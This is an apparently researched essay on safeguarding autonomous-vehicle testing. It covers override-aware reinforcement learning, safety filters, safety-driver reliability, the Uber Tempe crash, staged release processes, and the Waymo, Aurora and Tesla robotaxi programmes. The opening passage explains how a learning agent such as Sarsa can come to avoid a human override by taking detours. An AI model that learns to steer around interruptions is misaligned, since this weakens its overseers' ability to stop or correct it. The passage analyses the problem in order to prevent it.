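Suppose the best action at a junction is worth 10, but half the time an override imposes a stop worth 2. Q-learning values reaching the junction at 10, whereas Sarsa values it at 6. If a detour is worth 8, the Sarsa agent takes it to avoid the override, while the Q-learning agent goes to the junction. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if its calculation uses the action the agent would have chosen without the override.

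The proof for these two rules depends on conditions that would be hard to meet on a road:

- **Every situation must be reachable from every other.** A fatal crash breaks this condition, because nothing the car does afterwards can undo it.
- **The agent must keep trying every action in every situation.** This includes failing to brake for a pedestrian.
- **The override must sometimes not act while the agent is learning.** Its probability of acting can rise towards 100%, but only gradually. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, the override could fail to act 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000.

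Developers can accept such failures in simulation but not in traffic. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the controller's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, are not safely interruptible in their standard form. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a further difficulty for fleets, where interruptions may change the joint policy that a central server learns for several agents.

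A company that trains its controller from logs between test drives has more control over what the controller learns. It can record the controller's commands separately from the AEB's and avoid crediting the controller when the AEB prevents a crash. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is also likely to introduce bias. In driving, it would remove many of the close calls and make fast approaches look safe.

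### When a filter costs no performance

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, address the worry that a safety filter limits how good a controller can become. They assume the filter stays on permanently. They define a perfect filter as one that allows every action after which the system can still be guaranteed to avoid failure, and replaces all others.

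Let V* be the highest long-run reward that any controller can earn without ever risking failure. Oh and colleagues prove that if a controller comes within ε of the best possible reward while training with a perfect filter, then with the same filter in use it earns at least

V* − ε.

The filter blocks only actions that no completely safe controller could take, so the best safe behaviour remains available. Training is also safe throughout, and any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without the filter still converges with it, though the theorem does not bound how quickly.

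The researchers tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action and then an attempt to stop safely. It allowed no violations in any run, and the controllers trained with it did as well as or better than those trained without a filter. A less reliable filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

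Stopping is always safe in that simulation because the obstacles don't move. It isn't always safe on a road. Other vehicles hit Waymo's stationary cars from behind eight times in the 2020 data. Public roads fail most of the theorem's other conditions too:

| Condition | On public roads |
|---|---|
| Training starts in a state from which the car can always avoid failure | Strictly speaking, no such state may exist, because another driver can hit even a parked car |
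| The environment and the rewards follow fixed rules | Weather, road layouts and other people's behaviour change |
| The filter is perfect | Real filters miss some hazards and block some safe actions |
| The filter is the same in training and in use | Safety drivers vary in attention, and a driverless service removes them |
| Rewards are bounded | Developers can meet this condition |

The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a real filter has no drawbacks. It does show that the drawbacks come from the filter's imperfections rather than from filtering itself, so a developer whose AEB spoils too many runs should consider improving it before disabling it.

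A test's realism also depends on whether the filter will stay the same in deployment. If the finished car will have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a test with AEB on is more realistic than one with it off, because people will use the car with it on. If the safeguard is a safety driver who will later leave the car, the developer needs to know how the controller behaves alone.

Developers should keep recording what the controller proposes, even if the filter is permanent. Under a perfect filter, a controller that proposes driving into a wall gets the same reward as one that proposes the filter's safe replacement, so training doesn't teach it to prefer the safe action. A real filter sometimes misses the wall, and the unsafe proposal can then cause a crash.

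## The safety driver as a substitute for an automatic function

Developers who limit or switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually rely on the safety driver instead. To replace AEB, the driver has to notice a hazard, judge whether the car will deal with it, decide what to do, and brake or steer while there is still room. AEB reacts faster, and a driver's attention can lapse from boredom. But the driver recognises pedestrians independently of the car's software, and so doesn't share its classification errors.

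Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Four nights after the crash, the police had an officer in similar dark clothes stand on the same road with a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a second officer, driving the Uber car, could see the first when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the point of impact. The test was easy because the second officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone. Still, it suggests that a driver watching the road would have recognised Herzberg well before the software predicted a collision.

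### How much time the driver has

A car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary pedestrian needs about 22 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 9 m/s². If the automated driving system (ADS) normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², it starts braking 67 metres away. Until then, a car that has detected the pedestrian behaves the same as one that hasn't. If the car doesn't brake at 67 metres, it reaches the 22-metre point 2.2 seconds later. In that time the driver has to realise that it isn't braking, decide to intervene, and press the pedal.

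If the ADS normally brakes at 5 m/s², the safety driver sees the first sign of trouble at 40 metres and has only 0.9 seconds to react. Developers can therefore make a car easier to supervise by having it brake early and gently, even without improving its perception.

A cautious driver can take over before seeing what the car will do, but that ends more test runs. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system made an error or misclassified an object. This instruction limits a human safeguard in much the same way as a delay limits AEB, because it preserves test data but leaves less time to prevent a collision.

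Waymo's drivers probably intervened more readily. In the 2019 figures given earlier, its cars had roughly 1,000 disengagements for each contact that simulation predicted, although many of the disengagements may have been unrelated to any hazard. A safety driver who substitutes for AEB can evidently interrupt a test very often, which weakens the argument for switching off AEB to protect the data.

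In Tempe, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 74 metres from her, 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that it could have stopped in time if the driver had started braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That limit looks slightly too short. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. Using the NTSB's distances and braking rate, and ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect, the driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

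### Koopman and Osyk's argument

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the safety driver and the car as one combined system. They argue that a credible case for testing it on public roads has to show three things:

- The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
- The supervisor handles failures adequately.
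- The pattern of failures is one that a person can supervise effectively.

In its simplest form, their model is

harm rate = controller failure rate × probability that the supervisor fails to correct a failure.

The failure rate here counts only failures that would cause harm if nobody corrected them. The difficulty is that the two terms are connected, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

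| Controller failures | Share the driver fails to correct | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 0.1% | One per 1,000,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 5% | One per 200,000 miles |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | One per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the first row and the second, the controller comes to fail a tenth as often, but the test becomes five times as dangerous because the driver is 50 times as likely to miss a failure. An improvement raises the risk whenever the driver's chance of missing a failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. That chance can't exceed 100%, so further improvements eventually reduce the risk. In the third row, the controller fails so rarely that the test is fairly safe even with a poor supervisor.

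Testing is therefore most dangerous partway through the controller's improvement, when failures are too rare to keep the safety driver alert but still too common for the car to drive unsupervised. A company that relaxes supervision as its cars improve may do so just when the risk is highest. Customers who supervise a driver-assistance system face the same problem, usually with much less training.

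The requirement about failure patterns is easy to overlook. If a car at 45 mph suddenly steers into the oncoming lane, even a perfectly alert driver may not have time to correct it. Better supervision can't solve this, so developers need to find such failures before road testing or keep an automatic safeguard for them.

### How reliable are trained drivers?

Research supports the direction of Koopman and Osyk's effect better than its size, so developers cannot yet look up the right percentage for the table. The NTSB cites findings from several industries that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022), in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies showing a similar pattern, but they say that more research is needed to quantify the effect in driving.

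In Waymo's 2019 data, its cars had two angled or sideswipe contacts, and simulation predicted 23 more if the trained safety drivers had not taken over. The drivers therefore seem to have prevented about nine in ten of these contacts. Without them, such contacts would have happened about once every 250,000 miles. These estimates are rough because the numbers are small and depend on the simulation, and the two contacts that did happen may have been unavoidable.

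MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, is more pessimistic. It argues that human drivers can't provide reliable backup for automated vehicles, because research has shown that people make poor safety drivers. The two assessments are compatible, since a safeguard that misses one failure in ten is valuable alongside others but weak as the last line of defence against hitting a pedestrian.

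*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post that defends this kind of testing, accepts that the testing puts the public at risk and compares it with letting teenagers learn to drive under adult supervision. The comparison is fair for an immature ADS but weaker for a fairly good one. A learner's frequent mistakes keep the adult watching, whereas a fairly good ADS may drive for hours without a mistake.

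A supervisor's attention can lapse quickly, as Waymo found in 2012 and 2013, when it was still Google's self-driving project. It let employees who had not worked on the system supervise an early version on freeways after two hours of training. The employees knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them, but every one of them had shown clear inattention by the end. Some used personal devices extensively, and some fell asleep at the wheel.

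Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes. This comparison exaggerates how much attention declined, because a longer session gives more opportunities for a lapse. But if the chance of a lapse stayed at 11% for every 15 minutes, a session would have to last about two hours and 20 minutes to have a 66% chance of including one. Unless the longer sessions typically lasted that long, the drivers' attention probably did get worse over time. The drivers were employees who volunteered, received brief training and drove on freeways, so professional safety drivers in a busy city may do better.

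More controlled experiments support this. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) describes a test-track experiment that measured drivers' brain activity. As its title indicates, fatigue and underload were more pronounced when the car drove itself and the person served as a backup. A safety driver has to watch the road throughout, which may reduce underload but can itself be tiring.

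The takeover can also go badly. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) notes that drivers need considerable time to stabilise the car's speed and steering after taking control, whether or not they expected the takeover. Reaction time is therefore an incomplete measure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a driving-simulator study, also assesses the quality of each takeover, both objectively and by the driver's own rating.

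In laboratory studies of takeovers, the car often alerts the driver to take control. The safety driver in the Uber crash got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, so response times measured from such an alert would underestimate how long someone in her position needed to react.

### What the Tempe driver did

An inward-facing camera recorded Uber's driver throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. It occurred on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier.

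In about the last three minutes, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Her video-streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

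If a dangerous failure had happened at a random moment of that drive, there would have been about a one in three chance that she was looking down. That is far worse than the 5% in the second row of the table, though a driver can sometimes look up in time.

Uber's supervisors could have discovered this sort of behaviour by reviewing the videos, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the company's rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

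### Selection, training and drills

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, issued guidance on safety drivers in November 2019. A year later, the engineering standards body SAE International revised its own guidance, J3018, to incorporate it and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice (SAE, 2020). The two documents therefore largely represent one industry consensus, and their agreement isn't independent evidence that the measures work.

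AVSC (2019) recommends drivers with at least three years' experience, no recent serious traffic violations, and a habit of expecting the system to fail. It also recommends that companies screen them for drugs and criminal records, then train them in a classroom, on a closed course, and finally on public roads under supervision, with tests along the way.

These precautions are sensible, but the Tempe crash shows their limits. The driver had completed at least three weeks of training and supervised the same route 73 times. Uber taught its drivers to expect jaywalkers and to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB found that her licensing, experience and knowledge of the ADS were not factors in the crash, so she presumably knew how to supervise the car but didn't do it.

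Fault-injection drills are more specific to automated driving. Instructors impair part of the ADS or put it into a situation it can't handle, and the trainee has to take control. AVSC recommends doing this on a closed course or in a simulator, and never on public roads. The drills give drivers practice with failures they may rarely meet in normal testing.

Developers could also use drills to estimate the second term in Koopman and Osyk's model. A company would need about 300 drills without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a driver misses fewer than 1% of failures of a given type, and about 3,000 to show that the driver misses fewer than 0.1%. The estimate would probably still be too optimistic, because a trainee who expects a failure is more alert than a driver two hours into an uneventful night shift.

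### Breaks and attention monitoring

As a baseline, AVSC recommends a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers and refers companies to the rules for pilots, lorry drivers and railway workers. Waymo's early tests suggest that lapses can begin much sooner than two hours. Such breaks would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The driver had started her shift about two and a half hours earlier but had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

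Attention monitoring addresses her behaviour more directly. AVSC recommends monitoring and recording the driver's state, and either warning the driver immediately or reviewing the recordings periodically. When Uber resumed testing, it installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

A chime set to sound after three seconds would have sounded in Tempe about three seconds before impact. The car could still have stopped if hard braking began 1.1 seconds before impact, so the driver would have had nearly two seconds to look up and react. With a four-second limit, she would have had about 0.9 seconds. But the earlier chimes would probably have mattered more. A three-second limit would have triggered about seven in the last three minutes alone, and if supervisors had acted on the reports immediately, many more people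 would have had a chance to stop the test.

Gaze monitoring can't detect every lapse. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that a driver can look straight at a threat, with hands on the wheel, and still not understand the need to act. Waymo's programme therefore combines 20 countermeasures, including training, monitoring, flexible schedules and tasks that keep drivers engaged. Drivers also rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and anyone who reports six or more should consider a break.

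Favaro and colleagues say that more than ten years of testing have shown the framework to be useful, but this is the company's own judgement. The programme mainly targets unintentional lapses, so it complements rules against phone use. External audits can help enforce such rules. For example, AVSC reported in 2021 that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited the selection, training and oversight of test drivers at Argo AI, a self-driving company. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures without showing that the procedures keep drivers alert.

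Favaro and colleagues also criticise the suggestion in existing guidance that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. Such drivers may need to know less about the system's flaws, but they have less to do and so face a greater risk of fatigue and complacency. This is consistent with Koopman and Osyk's argument.

### A second person in the car

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to monitor the planned path and record unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars.

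The change made each car more dangerous, because the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet and had no colleague to spot a hazard or notice the driver using a phone. It also let the same workforce cover up to twice as many miles. If the risk per mile rises at all, doubling the mileage more than doubles the expected harm. Uber returned to two-person crews after the crash.

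A second person adds less protection than one might expect. If the driver misses 5% of failures and the colleague catches 80% of those, both miss only 1% of failures. But the colleague normally has to warn the driver, who then has to react, so a second person helps only with hazards that develop slowly enough. Both may also be distracted at the same time, for instance by the same conversation.

Waymo found further problems when it relied on colleagues to detect fatigue. The person in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face clearly and may be busy with other tasks. Some staff were reluctant to report a friend, and some drivers paid less attention to their own tiredness because they assumed their colleague would notice it. Waymo therefore treats the second person as one layer of protection and lets qualified drivers work alone with certain software releases.

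These findings concern fatigue, which is hard to see. A colleague would much more easily notice a driver who looks at a phone for a third of the trip, and most people would probably not stream a television show beside a co-worker. A second person is therefore likely to be better at preventing deliberate distraction than at preventing drowsiness.

AVSC recommends two-person crews in early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while someone else monitors the systems. This division of work is most useful early on, when there is most to record. But AVSC also warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, so a company has reason to keep the second person until it has evidence that one driver is enough.

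### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

An Arizona prosecutor concluded in March 2019 that the state had no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. In 2020, a grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had said that she was listening to the television show, not watching it, and was reading work messages on her company phone, but the NTSB attributed her distraction to her personal phone.

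The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system that person had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In the Tempe case, Uber switched off Volvo's AEB, limited its own emergency braking, removed the second operator from the car and rarely checked the videos of its drivers. It then relied on the driver alone to do a job that humans do badly, and she was the only person to face criminal charges.

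The main objection is that watching the road was her assigned duty. The NTSB called it her primary task and described the 26.5-second glance as a clear example of deliberate distraction. Uber prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video. She could also have braked at any time, so she had more control over the car than Elish's term implies. A driver who was watching carefully but had only 0.9 seconds to react would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone.

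Uber was also responsible. The company had already caught 18 drivers using phones, so it could foresee that another would. The NTSB considered her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and every participant in Waymo's early tests had become inattentive. It was reasonable to hold the driver accountable, but prosecuting only her did little to address the decisions that made her attention so important. The threat of prosecution may discourage safety drivers from watching television, but it is unlikely to prevent drowsiness, since vigilance can decline well before a person feels sleepy.

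## Stages of on-road testing

Developers can reduce how much depends on the safety driver by testing in stages. They learn something new at each stage, and at most stages they give up a protection. The table shows a common order, although companies often run several stages at once and sometimes return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What developers learn | Whom the controller can newly harm | Protection given up |
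|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles many scenarios, including very dangerous ones | Nobody | None |
| Closed course | How the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform | Test staff | The software can now move a real vehicle |
| Shadow mode | What the software would do in real traffic | Nobody, because a human drives | None |
| Supervised driving on limited roads | How other people react to the car | The safety driver and people on those roads | The fence around the test site |
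| Wider supervised driving | How the car copes with faster roads, worse weather and rarer situations | More people, at higher speeds | Some limits on speed, place and weather |
| Passengers | How pick-ups, drop-offs and riders' behaviour affect the car | Passengers | The rule that only trained staff ride |
| Observer or remote support | Whether the car handles emergencies by itself | The same people, at greater risk | A driver ready to take over |
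| No staff on board | Whether the car can manage without help on the spot | The same people | Someone who could stop the car or help after a fault |

Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, combines the early stages. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), its trucks rarely meet pedestrians on motorways, so the company uses test tracks to collect data on people crouching or lying in the road. It uses public roads to learn how other drivers respond, for example when a truck merges. Like Waymo, it can rerun safety drivers' interventions in simulation.

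Removing the safety driver is usually the largest step. In 2019, for example, Waymo's safety drivers seem to have prevented 23 of 25 angled and sideswipe contacts. Without them, the software would have had to become about 12 times better at avoiding such contacts to keep that risk the same.

Removing protections one at a time is also safer. If a company removes the safety driver and raises the speed limit in the same month, and near misses then increase, it can't tell which change caused the increase. Any delay in or cap on automatic emergency braking needs a fresh review before the driver leaves, because the braking becomes the last safeguard once the driver is gone. Remote staff can help a stopped car, but they are a poor substitute for emergency braking.

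### A release process for prototypes

A stage gate is a set of conditions that a developer must meet before testing moves to greater exposure or less supervision. Companies publish few details of theirs, but Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe a complete process from a German research project called UNICARagil. The project built four driverless vehicles from scratch and demonstrated them on a test track in May 2023, with passengers in three of them. It had five stages:

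1. Staff drove the vehicles manually at up to about 5 km/h.
2. Staff drove them manually on test sites without that speed limit.
3. The automated functions drove in a controlled environment, with safety drivers as a fallback.
4. The team rehearsed the demonstration without guests.
5. The vehicles drove in the public demonstration.

Four groups shared the work. Function developers built and tested components such as perception and planning, documented each component's known limitations, and formally released it. Safety engineers identified hazards, set safety requirements, and checked the developers' documents against them. An independent certification agency observed tests, reviewed the safety analysis, and recommended for or against release. A release committee then decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the next stage.

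Before automated driving could begin, the developers had to release perception, planning and motion control. One vehicle's lift for people with limited mobility needed its own release before the public demonstration. Loba and colleagues found that asking for too much evidence early delayed testing, while asking for too little defeated the purpose of requiring a release. By the last stage, the documents ran to about 700 pages per vehicle. Loba and colleagues warn that the committee must still review them thoroughly, whatever the agency recommends, but a committee could easily miss a serious limitation in that many pages.

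During tests, track marshals carried a radio emergency stop that could halt a vehicle immediately, and the team kept outsiders away from the vehicles' paths. The vehicles also had an experimental "safe halt" function. Because it was a prototype, the team treated it as a possible cause of dangerous behaviour rather than a protection. The same reasoning counts against treating a prototype ADS's own emergency braking as a substitute for a carmaker's proven AEB.

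Loba and colleagues judge the process a success, but they designed it themselves and used it for a demonstration on a closed track. The emergency stop suits such a track, where marshals can see the vehicles and stopping is nearly always safe, but on a public road a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. They also don't say what should make a team withdraw an approval or what it must retest after changing the software, and a company with cars on the road every day has to decide both.

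### Gates for a fleet in service

Limits on where and when a car may drive are more reliable if the software enforces them. In Tempe, Uber's system would engage only on routes the company had mapped, but the NTSB notes that the safety driver was responsible for observing the other limits, such as weather restrictions. Aurora says its software blocks roads outside the truck's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is supposed to operate. If visibility is too poor for the sensors, the truck slows down or pulls over.

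Aurora's main entry criterion for driverless operation is a completed safety case, a structured argument that the truck is acceptably safe in its ODD. Aurora can complete the case even if the truck fails some tests. If the truck fails a requirement, the company's Safety Review Board can have the problem fixed, have the risk reduced, or accept the risk. Accepting a minor failure may be sensible, but Aurora does not say how many failures the board accepted before launch.

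Stop conditions define when a company should investigate, restrict or suspend testing. Aurora gives a rising rate of hard braking as an example of a warning sign. This measure is useful, but a developer can lower the rate by limiting the brakes. Uber's one-second delay and force caps would have lowered it without making the cars safer, so a developer should also count the times the system determined that hard braking was needed.

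### One software release at Waymo

Waymo's employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company applies before it deploys a new release. Suppose Waymo has a version that can drive in denser fog. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Targets.** The people responsible for each test method propose targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves them. Fixing the targets before the evaluation makes it harder to lower them after a bad result.
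2. **Simulated conflicts.** Engineers run the new version through scenarios in which another road user creates a danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that they record collisions and serious injuries in each scenario and then combine the results. One benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.
3. **Predicted collisions.** Analysts estimate collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using both real collisions and counterfactual simulations. They compare the rates with those of human drivers and of earlier releases.
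4. **Other checks.** These cover traffic rules, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, unnecessary stops, cybersecurity and unresolved bugs, among other things.
5. **Decision.** The steering committee makes a recommendation, and the safety board decides whether and how to release the software. It could leave out the denser fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in some cities than in others.
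6. **Monitoring.** Staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions and can suspend all or part of the service.

The mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. Suppose Waymo expects one serious collision every five million miles but can't rule out one every million miles. If it caps the first phase at 100,000 miles, it should expect no more than 0.1 serious collisions, even at the higher rate.

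Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Waymo grades simulated conflicts in groups, which could hide such a failure. For example, the old version might collide in 20 of 1,000 pedestrian scenarios, while the new one avoids 15 of those collisions but collides in five scenarios that the old one handled safely. The total would fall from 20 to 10 despite the five new collisions. Waymo's separate reviews of bugs and high-severity scenarios might catch them, but a developer should look at every new failure individually.

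The board weighs all the criteria together and gives none priority, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Weighing the criteria together allows for judgement but also gives the board room to excuse a bad result. Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict Waymo's approval process is. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

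### Uber's return to a smaller test

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars could drive themselves in the city at up to 45 mph, by day or night and in most weather. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices where the speed limit was 25 mph. The cars' maximum speed was still 25 mph at the end of August 2019.

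Uber sensibly returned to an earlier stage of testing, reducing exposure and restoring protections, including Volvo's automatic emergency braking and the second crew member. A short loop also makes it easy to compare software versions, because the cars meet the same junctions on every lap. However, it soon stops producing new situations, so a good record there is weak evidence of how the cars will perform on other roads.

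### How Waymo and Aurora removed the driver

In its application to operate driverless vehicles, Waymo said it had introduced cars without a test driver in the Phoenix area after driving five million miles on public roads. It also cited more than a billion simulated miles a year. In the 2019 and 2020 data discussed earlier, Waymo still drove about 94 miles with a safety driver for every mile with nobody behind the wheel.

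According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo reviews readiness again when it changes the software, the vehicle or the ODD, and delays any step that isn't ready. Waymo's methods and simulated mileage are known only from its own accounts. Its expansion is easier to verify, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports that it was operating in 14 cities by September 2026.

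Aurora launched driverless freight trips between Dallas and Houston in late April 2025. To support the decision, it had simulated fatal crashes that involved human-driven trucks on that route between 2018 and 2022. It reported that its software would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle the software could have been driving. Only Aurora has made this claim, and the 29 exclude crashes that another driver started, which a truck is less able to prevent.

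On trips where Aurora expected bad weather, an observer rode in the back of the cab. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) explains that if the truck pulled over, the observer could drive it the rest of the way. Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for this because its vehicle contained prototype parts.

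Aurora insisted that putting a human observer back in the driver's seat was unnecessary for safety, citing 2.7 million tests. Its *Updating our driverless operations* also cited more than 6,000 driverless miles, which is only a few dozen one-way trips. Aurora said the observer would not operate the truck, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed.

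Someone who can reach the brakes provides some of a safety driver's protection, even if the company calls the trip driverless. Anyone assessing Aurora's record therefore needs to know which miles were driven with a person within reach of the brakes. Aurora's trucks still carried an observer in February 2026, when Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reported that the company had added a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix.

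An ordinary safety driver can't supervise the vehicles made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because they have no steering wheel. A developer of such a vehicle can add temporary controls for testing, but then has to consider whether the test vehicle behaves like the finished one. In August 2026, US regulators gave Zoox permission to charge for rides in its vehicles in Las Vegas.

### Tesla's robotaxis

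Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes between July and November 2025 in roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. She compares this with an estimate of one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. The comparison may be unfair to Tesla if its reports include contacts too minor to count in that estimate, but the monitors may also have prevented some crashes.

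Remote support also caused problems. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car with a monitor on board. In July 2025 one operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Aurora avoids this risk because its remote staff can advise a truck but can't drive it, according to its reply in *Company responses to RAO letter*, from Senator Markey's office.

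Tesla began testing without monitors on board in December 2025, although staff may have followed in another car. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reports, citing an independent tracking site, that the unsupervised fleet in Austin had peaked at eight cars and had apparently fallen to four nearly a year after the service opened.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars without permanent manual controls. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records the launch and opens an audit of how Tesla certified the car. Tesla told the regulator that it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually.

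By mid-November 2026, the federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* divides them into two groups:

- **Robotaxi service.** Four crashes happened in Austin at 5 mph or less, and nobody was hurt. In two of them, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. One of the four cars had a safety monitor on board, although the crashes appear in the data for driverless systems.
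- **Supervised testing.** Four crashes involved Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers. One happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential.

Soha concludes that high speed remains the programme's greatest technical obstacle. Four crashes are too few to show this, especially since the public can't tell who was at fault. The low speeds in Austin are not strong evidence of safety either, because the driverless cars mostly keep to slow streets and stay off highways.

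Tesla also reports no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The figure excludes cars with monitors or test drivers. If each car drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would have averaged more than 50 driverless cars. Either the fleet grew very quickly after the tracking site counted four, or the site missed many cars.

In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence and makes no finding on whether the allegation is true.

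### Testing by customers

Tesla also sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to ordinary drivers, who have to watch the road and take over when necessary. Earlier versions had "Beta" in the name. FSD is legally a driver-assistance system, but Tesla can learn from customers' driving and send improved software to their cars, so in effect its customers supervise a test.

The case for this model is the amount and variety of data it can provide. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that a federal investigation of FSD covers about 3.2 million vehicles. If one in ten of them used the software for 1,000 miles a year, they would drive 320 million miles a year with it, over 50 times what Waymo's supervised cars drove in 2019. Customers also drive on roads and in weather that a small test fleet might not encounter for years.

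The objection to using customers as test supervisors is that the company gives up most of the controls that make a staged test safer. It doesn't select or train the supervisors as a test operator would, and it doesn't plan their routes or limit their hours. Other road users bear the risk wherever a customer chooses to drive.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras and should warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A developer running a staged test could have kept its cars out of such conditions until the warning worked.

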